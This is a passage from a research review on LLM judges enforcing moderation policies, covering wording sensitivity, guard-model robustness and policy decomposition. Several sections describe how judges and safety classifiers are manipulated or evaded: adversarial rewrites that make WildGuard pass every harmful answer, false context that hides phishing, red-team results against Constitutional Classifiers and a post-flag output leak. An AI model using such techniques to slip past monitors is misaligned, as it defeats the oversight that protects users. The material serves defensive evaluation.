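To test a change in the standard itself, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. In the strict version, they used words such as "any" and "no exceptions" and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. In the lenient version, they limited the policy to clear and significant violations and told the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

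Switching the policy from strict to lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. Across all five judges, 515 of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, which shows that the judges took the policy into account.

Weng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell them apart. After subtracting rerun noise, the change of standard flipped about 65% of DeepSeek's verdicts, roughly seven times as many as moving the exception did. Even for Gemini, the change of standard had about three times the effect of the most disruptive rewrite. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rewrites had no measurable effect.

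The claim holds up better for small changes in the standard. Another set of rewrites only softened the policy's verbs, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". For the four small judges, this produced excess flips of −2.5% to 6.1%, about the same as rewrites that kept the meaning. So changing the verbs alone seems to have little effect on how strict these judges are. The lenient policy's large effect probably came from its other changes, such as the new instruction for doubtful cases, although the experiment didn't test them separately.

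The verdicts moved in the right direction, but they may have moved too far. The researchers call a record "clear" if people gave it the same label under a strict and a lenient standard. The four small judges still flipped 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear records. People had worked from different instructions, so their labels don't match these two policies exactly, but a judge that interpreted strictness as they did would have flipped far fewer. A policy owner who loosens a rule slightly could therefore change enforcement much more than intended.

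### "Unreasonable" flips and the invariance score

The study also reports that 18% to 43% of the small judges' flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear records after a rewrite that kept the meaning. These are percentages of all flips, not of all verdicts, and some of those flips are rerun noise.

If a judge ignored wording and its flips were random and evenly spread, about 40% of them would still count as unreasonable. This is because three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, and for most of the judges about two thirds of the relevant records were clear (3/5 × 2/3 = 40%). This explains how GPT-5.6-sol could have no excess flips and still have an unreasonable share of 31%. The rate of excess flips on clear records alone is more useful, and it was between 2.7% and 6.5% for the four small judges.

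The unreasonable share also dominates the study's overall measure, the Policy Invariance Score:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flips + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × unreasonable share).

Negative excess flips and negative scores both count as zero. GPT-5.6-sol loses nothing for excess flips or direction, but its unreasonable share lowers its score to 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31, or about 0.54, which the researchers class as "fragile". GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.70, although it was more sensitive to the rewrites. A judge whose flips after rewrites were all rerun noise would score only about 0.40, even if all its strict-to-lenient flips went the right way. The researchers chose the weights themselves and set the factor of 5 so that the worst judge would score near zero. Looking at excess flips and rerun noise separately is a better way to compare judges.

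### Irrelevant details and a different policy

Adding a version number, a review date or similar metadata to the policy flipped between 2.5% of verdicts (Gemini) and 10.5% (GPT-5.4 mini). After subtracting the flips expected from rerunning the judge, the effect is roughly 4% for GPT-5.4 mini, 3% for Claude Haiku, 1% for Gemini and zero for DeepSeek. Still, 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", which is probably more lopsided than random flips would be. Official-looking metadata may make a policy seem stricter. It doesn't help the judge, so an operator can keep it in a separate file.

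The researchers repeated the main tests with a second policy, organised around different categories of risk. Average excess flips for the three equivalent rewrites ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%, but the order of the judges changed. GPT-5.4 mini went from the least sensitive of the four small judges to the most sensitive. Claude Haiku became the least sensitive, although its rerun noise rose from 0.7% to 7.6%. A judge's stability under another policy is therefore weak evidence about its stability under the forum's. The study did not test very long policies, because people had to check every rewrite.

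### Twelve prompts for the same judge

Wording appeared to have a much larger effect in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026). Six chatbots each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a publicly available safety test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers using 12 prompts.

All the prompts defined a harmful answer in the same way, as one that gives specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request. They differed in the instructions around this definition. Half told the judge to examine the answer claim by claim, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Within each half, some prompts described the judge as an expert and others used neutral language. Each combination had three wordings. These are the shares of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge called harmful:

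| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, neutral | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall, expert | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall, neutral | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Averaged over all six chatbots, the rate was 13.6% for an overall assessment and 10.7% for a claim-by-claim one. It was 12.9% with neutral language and 11.4% with the expert role. The choice among the three wordings usually changed the rate more than either of these choices did.

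Wording 3 gave the highest rate in every row, though it contains no obvious request for more strictness. Its expert version describes the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others use "senior AI safety evaluator" and "expert in AI safety assessment". A policy writer could hardly have predicted from these phrases that the measured rate would more than double.

Most of the variation came from requests about copyright. Across the prompts, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points for copyright, by at most 5.4 points for any other category, and not at all for harassment. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so that variation alone would move the overall rate by about 10 points. This is probably because the definition of harm is based on specific, actionable information, which is a natural test for bomb-making instructions but doesn't settle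 whether a chatbot may paraphrase a song. When the definition doesn't decide a case, other words in the prompt can influence the verdict more.

The choice of prompt could also change which chatbot looked safer. With the first claim-by-claim expert prompt, the judge called 7.9% of GLM-5's answers harmful and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet's. With the first overall expert prompt, the figures were 15.0% for GLM-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek stayed the least safe of the six under every prompt. The answers had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

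### Why the two studies differ so much

The 24.2-point figure is the gap between the two most extreme of Zhang's 12 prompts, for the chatbot with the largest gap. Weng and colleagues' 9.1% is an average over many records, comparing one original policy with one kind of rewrite. Two of Zhang's prompts typically differ by much less than 24.2 points. The average difference between two prompts picked at random, calculated from the published rates, is about 10 points for DeepSeek's answers and about 5.5 points across all six chatbots.

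Some prompts also asked for a different procedure, so they differed in more than wording. The annotators certified that the policy rewrites were equivalent, but nobody did so for the three wordings of each combination. For copyright, the judge also received an unusually large group of cases that the definition did not settle.

Random variation between reruns probably explains little of the gap, although Zhang didn't measure it. Verdicts that flip at random in opposite directions mostly cancel out in an overall rate, and they wouldn't make wording 3 the strictest every time. Some of the smaller figures may be unreliable. For example, the paper gives GLM-5's range as 18.6 points in its main results and 6.4 in an appendix.

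### Definitions and thresholds

Most advice on writing policies for models comes from practitioners, and only some of it has been tested in published work. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti formerly led safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook respectively. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* (2024), written before they worked on CoPE, they recommend defining each important term once and using it consistently. They report that without a list of protected groups, a model applying a hate-speech policy may leave out gender or include hobbyists. AWS also tells users of its Nova models to provide clear definitions.

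There is good evidence that vague rules cause models to disagree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five open models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half the conversations, and for a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree in more than 85%.

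The researchers then told the models how to interpret the five rules that caused the most disagreement, for example by reading the words narrowly or by following the rule's purpose. Disagreement usually fell, though the best instruction depended on the rule. The asthma forum could add that "offer" covers only medicine a member already has. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so the owner would still have to check that this definition is the intended one.

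Applying a policy to specific cases is a better way to find vague terms than asking a model whether the policy is clear. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) wrote some policies that sounded decisive but led to disagreement in practice, and others that sounded vague but led to agreement. Models asked to rate the ambiguity directly failed to tell the two kinds apart, while a method based on applying the policies to specific cases succeeded.

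In that method, several raters, either people or models playing different stakeholders, say whether the policy allows each case. If x is the average answer, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the case's ambiguity is 4x(1 − x), and the policy's score is the average ambiguity over all cases. The Mill Street post would have an ambiguity of 1 if five of ten moderators would allow it, and 0.36 if nine would. Simulated ratings correlated with human disagreement on university speech policies, the only area where the two were compared, so simulation is an easy way to find problems but not a replacement for asking the forum's moderators.

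The strict-to-lenient test is the best available evidence on thresholds. It suggests that a policy should state how serious a violation must be and what the judge should do in doubtful cases, rather than rely on the difference between "must not" and "should avoid". If the judge returns a probability, the policy's owner can also adjust the cut-off for flagging without changing the policy, which allows smaller changes in strictness.

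Vys' *Part 1*, an account of writing a teenage self-harm policy with Zentropi, also recommends explicit defaults and clearly limited outcomes. The policy sorts posts into four outcomes: removal, a warning with no promotion, no promotion alone, or no action. Posts expressing active suicidal thoughts are removed in the version for ages 13 to 15 but get a warning and no promotion in the version for ages 13 to 17. The account explains these choices but gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether models apply the policy well.

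### Exceptions and examples

Willner and Chakrabarti recommend putting a rule's exceptions before the things it forbids, and describing allowed content before prohibited content. They think a model works through the sections in order and assigns text to the first one it fits. They say other arrangements give worse results, but they publish no measurements, and their experience was with models from 2023 and early 2024.

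Weng and colleagues confirmed that the position of an exception can matter, at least for small models. They counted how many verdicts changed but didn't measure whether the changes were improvements, so their results don't show which position is better. Exceptions were also a common source of mistakes in SafePyramid. The forum's owner could write one version of the policy with the pharmacy exception before the ban and another with it after, then compare how many labelled posts the model judges correctly under each.

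One test gives some support for including examples in a policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, used GPT-4o mini to sort requests for Spotify playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. Adding facts and examples to the policy in stages raised average accuracy, but the effect varied between categories. This is consistent with the Bluesky results, which improved with detailed rules. Because the researchers added facts and examples together, the test doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

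Willner and Chakrabarti suggest giving both examples that fit a category and similar ones that don't. For the forum, a pair might be "I have a spare inhaler you can have" and "The pharmacy has spare inhalers". They admit that policies written this way can be tedious to maintain, and in their own sample policy, the list of what counts as hate crime text mistakenly ends with an item that doesn't count.

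### Length and output format

More detail in a policy helps when it settles cases, but extra words alone don't. Palla and colleagues also rewrote the Spotify policy in several styles with nearly the same content. Accuracy was highest with a version that used sections and bullet points and lowest with a wordy one. It also differed between plain text and the data formats XML, YAML and JSON. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend headings, lists and bold type for defined terms. This fits the result for structured text, although nobody seems to have tested the bold type separately.

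Accuracy was almost the same with two edited versions of the Spotify policy, 78.9% with altered punctuation and 79.0% with shortened text, but the verdicts on some requests differed. Editing a policy can therefore change which users have their posts removed even when accuracy stays the same.

Judges may also give each rule less weight when the policy is long. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's model specification. In one conversation, a chatbot said melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

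A judge's verdict on the whole list of rules conflicted with its verdicts on the separate rules in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had 57. Some of this increase is expected because each added rule gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable texts when it sees any one rule alone, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 4% of them at least once over two rules and 68% over 57. Some of the conflicts may therefore come from mistakes on single rules that the judge avoids when it sees the full list.

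Stating how the rules fit together seems to reduce conflicts. Liao and colleagues had Gemma 4 revise the 57 rules ten times and kept the two most promising revisions. Both added exemptions and an order of priority. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the revisions removed conflicts in 18% and 21% of new conversations and created conflicts in 4%. But new exemptions can reduce conflicts by forbidding less, so people should check that such a revision still forbids what they want it to.

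The best output format depends on the model. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the final answer reduced conflicts for three of the six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. AWS suggests asking for explanations, which make a verdict easier to review, but it gives no evidence that they make verdicts more accurate.

Requiring a strict format can also produce unreadable replies. When Weng and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash for its verdict as JSON, it returned malformed replies in 153 of 735 runs with equivalent rewrites of the policy, even though its replies to the original policy had been readable for those records. The other three small judges returned no malformed replies. If a forum's software treated every unreadable reply as "does not violate", about a fifth of posts could go up without a verdict.

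## Unfamiliar text and text written to sway the judge

The forum's owner controls the policy's wording but not how members write their posts. One member might offer a spare inhaler in a one-line advertisement, while another might offer one at the end of a long story about a camping trip. If the forum's test set contains mostly advertisements, the judge's score is weak evidence of how accurately it judges the stories.

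Suppose a judge misses 5% of the offers in advertisements and 90% of those in stories. If 2% of the offers in the test set are in stories and the rest are in advertisements, the judge's recall on that set is about 93%. If half of all offers later appear in stories, recall falls to about 53%, even though the judge and the policy haven't changed.

A member who knows about the judge may also write a post to get past it. A language model receives the policy and the post as one sequence of words, and only its training leads it to follow the policy as instructions and treat the post as evidence. A model can confuse the two. Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* and found that two sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

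An average error rate poorly predicts how often deliberate manipulation succeeds, because an author can keep trying. If 2% of the possible versions of a forbidden post get past the judge, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

### The same answers in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested accidental and deliberate changes to text separately. The researchers took 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of the rewritten answers, so a judge's verdicts should have stayed the same. The researchers then altered the original answers in three ways meant to mislead a judge, leaving the harmful content in place.

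The table shows the false negative rates of four small guard models: the classifier that comes with HarmBench, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

| | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Most damaging deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

The story style made the HarmBench classifier miss 12 more of the 50 harmful answers, but it made Llama Guard wrongly flag a few more acceptable ones. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Unfamiliar styles therefore don't always make a judge more lenient.

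WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers, but two of the three deliberate changes made it classify every harmful answer as safe. No other judge missed every harmful answer, although a stronger version of one change raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate to 94%. Telling the judges to call the answer safe had almost no effect.

The original scores may also be too high. Three of the judges were released after the test data, so their developers may have trained them on it. All four are older guard models with their own definitions of harm, so they are weak evidence about how a large current model would apply a supplied policy.

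Layout can affect the verdicts of larger general-purpose models too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On two of the three benchmarks that included layout tests, average scores were lowest after changes such as extra spaces or blank lines, and higher after paraphrasing. But each of these benchmarks had only ten original items, so a single changed verdict could move a score by ten percentage points.

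### Manipulation of current models

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three open GLM models, the decision model Jev and some older guards. Plain instructions to the judge and claims of good intentions reversed at most 6% of any general-purpose model's decisions to block harmful requests to a chatbot. GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5% of its decisions on a rerun of the same inputs, so an effect of 6% or less is hard to distinguish from noise.

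One change had a much larger effect. After it, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had previously blocked, compared with 9% for Jev. But the change also made the requests milder, so passing them may have been correct. The researchers didn't check what a chatbot would have written in reply.

The judges had more trouble with phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Adding false supporting information to the emails made GPT-6 Astra miss 33% of the phishing it had previously caught, compared with 29% for Jev, 28% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 8% and 11% for the GLM models. A different change made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, but had no effect on Jev. Llama Guard's verdicts never changed when it judged the same text again, so random variation can't explain its result.

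Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists manipulation better when a rule gives it something definite to check. Recognising phishing, by contrast, requires weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together. The explanation is plausible but rests on only one phishing collection. If it is right, the forum's ban on offering prescription medicine should be harder to get around than a ban on "untrustworthy" posts.

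A judge can also be hard to sway simply because it is strict. Jev wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, while the GPT and GLM judges flagged 9% to 17%. These requests resembled harmful ones, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

### Judging answers from chatbots under attack

Researchers also use judges to measure how often an attack makes a chatbot give harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,642 answers, which four open chatbots gave to 100 HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. People rated each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments and found 95% agreement.

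The researchers describe three ways the answers could differ from a judge's usual test data: an attack can distort the text (attack shift), each chatbot has its own style (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). These shifts also interact. For example, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests, but 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's.

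On a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50%, all four judges scored close to chance: AegisGuard 51%, Llama Guard 3 54%, JailJudge 56% and the HarmBench classifier 59%. Changing the threshold didn't fix this, and averaging their scores helped little because the judges often made the same mistakes. By contrast, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for the HarmBench classifier on 596 answers from the classifier's own validation set.

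Much of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged, and found about 22% of them harmful. (The paper's counts support this figure, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are obvious refusals and 100 look harmful, but only 22 are. A judge that flags exactly those 100 classifies 922 of the 1,000 answers correctly. On a sample drawn only from the 100, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the same judge scores 50%.

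The result therefore shows that these judges were bad at separating harmful answers from ones that merely looked harmful, but they may still do better than chance on chatbot answers in general. Some disagreements may also reflect different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work, while Llama Guard has its own list of harms.

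Even so, such mistakes can badly distort published safety scores. Researchers often count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the answers the attack produces. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 1,000 independent harmless answers, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this made the attack that had looked most successful the least successful. The correction is rough, because several flagged answers are more likely than one to include a harmful answer, but false flags clearly make a chatbot look less safe than it is. Misses like those in *Know Thy Judge* have the opposite effect. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers before counting an attack as successful.

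### What carries over to ordinary posts

Few forum posts look like the output of a chatbot under attack, so these results don't suggest that accuracy would be 55% in ordinary moderation. But Gemini had a similar problem to the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. It rarely flagged acceptable posts in the random Bluesky sample, but it flagged most of the acceptable posts that Bluesky had already labelled. An operator who uses one judge to recheck another's flags should measure its accuracy on flagged posts, because its accuracy on all posts could be much higher.

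Guard models can also be less accurate on new text that isn't garbled. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 dropped by 6.5 points. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts. But 135 of the new prompts were harmful, and many were disguised as business or research requests, so they may have been harder to recognise. The comparison can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a guard's score on a public test isn't a reliable guide to how well it will handle a new kind of scam on a forum.

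### Classifiers trained from a constitution

Anthropic has trained classifiers to withstand manipulation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted content about chemical weapons, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as ways to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote prompts and replies for each category. The team then varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known forms of manipulation, and added ordinary harmless text. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the chatbot writes them. Changing the rules means generating new examples and retraining, but people don't have to label thousands of texts.

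With the classifiers, the chatbot refused more than 95% of manipulation attempts not used in training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%.

These classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, so a reply could look harmless without the prompt that gave its words another meaning. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a classifier read both together. To reduce computation, they later added a *probe*, a classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activity and needs very little computation of its own. It screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The table compares four versions and shows how much computation each uses relative to the first.

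| | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In one serious failure, an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic says the final version uses about 1% as much computation as the chatbot. It refused requests at a rate of 500 per million, and some of those refusals may have been correct.

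The savings are clear, but the improvement in security from the first version to the last is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the testing programme also broke the third version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. And the counts depend on language models, which graded the answers against lists of specific information.

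All these tests concern weapons, for which the laboratory can carry out long training and thousands of hours of attacks. The tests don't show how well the method would work for harassment.

### Safeguards for other operators

An operator can mark where the judged text begins and ends, and tell the judge to treat everything inside as data. Li and colleagues marked the text this way for the GPT and GLM judges but didn't test them without the markers, so their results don't show how much the markers helped. Markers also don't show whether evidence in the text is true. The forum should separate what a member writes from facts it has verified, such as the age of an account, and tell the judge which is which.

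If the forum trains its own classifier, it can include many styles and languages in both the violating and the acceptable examples. If only the violations came in unusual styles, the classifier might learn to flag the style. An operator who uses a ready-made judge can include the same variety in the test set.

Having people review low-confidence verdicts may catch some manipulation. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Jev passed seven harmful requests after manipulation that it had previously flagged, and its confidence was low each time. Hiding a judge's probabilities from users seems less useful, because attackers who saw only the decisions succeeded about as often as those who saw the probabilities, though they generally needed more attempts.

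Retesting is the most direct check. Dev and colleagues' free software restyles labelled texts, makes other versions in which the correct verdict changes, and lets people review all of these before a judge sees them. When the researchers inserted violations into 16 records of AI agents' actions, Claude Opus 4.5 found 11 and the other three judges found 14 each. The forum could run similar tests on its own posts, repeat them whenever the model changes, and add new kinds of post as moderators find them.

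The test should also cover the surrounding software. In Sharma and colleagues' trials, one apparent bypass of the classifiers was caused by a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the reply, but the system then showed the user up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words.

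## Splitting a policy into separate questions

Long policies are hard for models to apply partly because the model has to work out how exceptions and conditions change what other rules require. An operator can move some of this work to ordinary software by asking the model a yes/no question about each part of the policy and having the software combine the answers. The software applies the same logic every time, so the model only has to read the text correctly.

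### From questions to a verdict

Suppose the asthma forum replaces its ban on offering medicine with this policy:

> Rule: A post may not offer a prescription medicine to another member.
> Exception: A member may offer an unopened medicine if the post tells the recipient to check with a pharmacist first.
> Condition: If the medicine is for a child, the post must also tell the recipient to check with the child's doctor.

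A member then writes:

> I have an unopened blue inhaler your six-year-old could have. Check with your pharmacist first.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the post offer a prescription medicine to another member? | Yes |
| B | Does it say the medicine is unopened? | Yes |
| C | Does it tell the recipient to check with a pharmacist? | Yes |
| D | Is the medicine for a child? | Yes |
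| E | Does it tell the recipient to check with the child's doctor? | No |

The post violates the policy if

A and not (B and C and (not D or E)).

B and C are true, so the exception would normally allow the offer. But D is true and E is false, so the post fails the condition and the forum removes it. The forum can also tell the member specifically that the post didn't mention the child's doctor.

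A mistake on a single question can still make the verdict wrong. If the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the verdict on this post will be right about 87% of the time. The software can stop after question A for most posts, because they don't offer medicine.

The questions can go to the model separately or together. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, Gemini 3 Flash answers 15 questions about each response in parallel calls. Each call contains only one question, so the model can't excuse a failure on one because of a success on another. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026) also tells the model to judge each criterion independently, and lets it reply that it can't tell. An operator who allows that reply has to decide how it affects the verdict. An example prompt from Liu and colleagues instead lists the policies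 as numbered steps in one call. The model answers yes or no for each, then draws the conclusion itself.

SafePyramid's middle-level policies use similar logic. In the conversation about storing voice recordings, the chatbot breaks six rules under the easiest policy. At the middle level, exceptions cancel three of those violations but add new requirements, two of which the chatbot fails. Conditions also put it in violation of two rules it had followed under the easiest policy, for a total of 6 − 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 broken rules.

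### Judging SafePyramid one rule at a time

SafePyramid (Zhang et al.) tested three models on whole policies and again on one rule at a time. Each score below is an average across four levels of strictness. When a chatbot has broken six rules, two of the levels require the model to list exactly those six, and the other two allow one wrongly listed rule and one missed rule.

| | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented system | Average |
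|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 55.7 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, rule by rule | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |

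The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model nearly matched GPT-5.5, but splitting the policy doesn't explain all of the improvement. The researchers had organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule beforehand, so the judge didn't have to search about 30 rules for the exceptions and conditions that mattered.

The easiest level comes closer to testing splitting alone, because its rules are independent and leave little to organise. At that level, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gained 8.5 points and the smaller one 2.6, while GPT-5.5 lost 6.2. GPT-5.5's loss reflects only a small rise in mistakes, from about 0.6 per policy to between 0.7 and 0.8. GPT-5.5 also refused more cases when given the whole policy, so its two scores cover slightly different cases. Still, these results show no sign that splitting a list of simple rules helps a strong model.

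Organising the policy is useful in itself because the operator does it once and can use the result for every text. This is fairly easy in SafePyramid, where each exception names the rule it cancels. In real policies these links are often unstated, so someone who knows the policy has to find them.

Weaker judges still scored poorly when they judged one rule at a time. DynaGuard 8B scored 17.1 at the easiest level and below 2 at the others.

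A model can also organise some of the work itself. The researchers gave 900 of the cases to coding agents, which can plan their work, run programs and check intermediate results. Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 55.2 to 60.4 when it worked through the agent Claude Code. Nearly all of the gain came from the harder levels. Its score rose from 52.6 to 62.0 on the level with exceptions and conditions, and from 35.4 to 42.6 on the level with the invented system. GPT-5.4 gained about two points with each of two agents. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for breaking the policy down and checking each rule. That's plausible, but the agents were free to work as they liked, and some of the gain may come from spending more computation on each case.

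### How false positives add up

Suppose the software flags a text whenever the judge finds that it breaks any rule. If the judge wrongly finds a violation of each rule in a fraction f of acceptable texts, and its mistakes on the n rules are independent, the software wrongly flags a fraction 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of acceptable texts.

| False positive rate per rule | 10 rules | 30 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
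| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

A judge that seems excellent on each rule, with a 1% false-positive rate, would flag about 26% of acceptable texts across 30 rules if its errors were independent. If 2.7% of posts were violations, as in the random Bluesky sample, and the judge caught 90% of them, only about one in eleven flagged posts would be a violation.

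This may be why Shieldstral, which answered ten questions about each Bluesky post, flagged 34% of the random sample. A false positive rate of about 4% per question would produce that result if the mistakes were independent.

A judge's mistakes on different rules probably aren't independent, because the same odd post can set off several rules. If each of 30 rules wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable posts, the full set would wrongly flag 1% of them if the mistakes all fell on the same posts, and 30% if they never overlapped. An operator can estimate the actual rate by running the full set of questions on a sample of acceptable posts.

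Error rates also differ between rules. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications, two people agreed on 89.6% of yes/no criteria, and a single model judgment agreed with a person on 89.9%. Those criteria were all relevant to the text, whereas most of a forum's rules are irrelevant to a given post. Suppose a post comes close to breaking two rules, each with a 10% false positive rate, and the other 28 each have a rate of 0.1%. The overall false positive rate would be about 21%, almost all of it from the two relevant rules. An operator should therefore work first on the rules that ordinary posts come close to breaking.

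### Separate thresholds and second checks

If the judge returns a probability for each rule, the operator can set a lower threshold for rules where a miss does more harm, such as the forum's ban on offering medicine. The overall false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the rates for the separate rules, whether or not their mistakes overlap. An operator willing to accept 3% overall could allow 1% for the medicine rule and divide the remaining 2% among the other rules.

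Checking such low rates takes a lot of posts. If a rule flags none of 3,000 acceptable posts, it could still wrongly flag as many as 0.1% of acceptable posts in general. However, the same posts can be used to test every rule.

Another option is to judge the flagged rules again and keep only the flags that the second check confirms. This adds few checks for acceptable texts, because 30 rules that each wrongly flag 1% of them produce an average of 0.3 flags per text. If the second check repeated 10% of the wrong flags, the share of acceptable texts with at least one wrong flag would fall from 26% to 3%, but if it repeated 96% of them, the share would fall only to 25%.

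The second case may better describe a judge's most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. Less confident mistakes should be easier to catch.

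A second check is more likely to help if it uses information the first one lacked, such as the rest of the thread. It also makes a real violation easier to miss, because both checks have to recognise it.

### Separate questions compared with an overall judgment

In moderation, a model asked about one rule at a time may still fail to apply that rule. Zhang and colleagues gave models only one criterion at a time, yet the models often returned the same verdict when two criteria required opposite ones. The 12-prompt study included claim-by-claim instructions, but it had no human labels, so it can't show whether those instructions made the verdicts more accurate.

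More direct evidence comes from outside moderation. Rao and Callison-Burch had their three language models judge 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, both with one criterion per call and with all of a text's criteria in one call. The pairs came from nine datasets with human labels, giving 27 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in only four, two in favour of each method. The two datasets with only yes/no criteria are the most like a policy, and in all six comparisons on them, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

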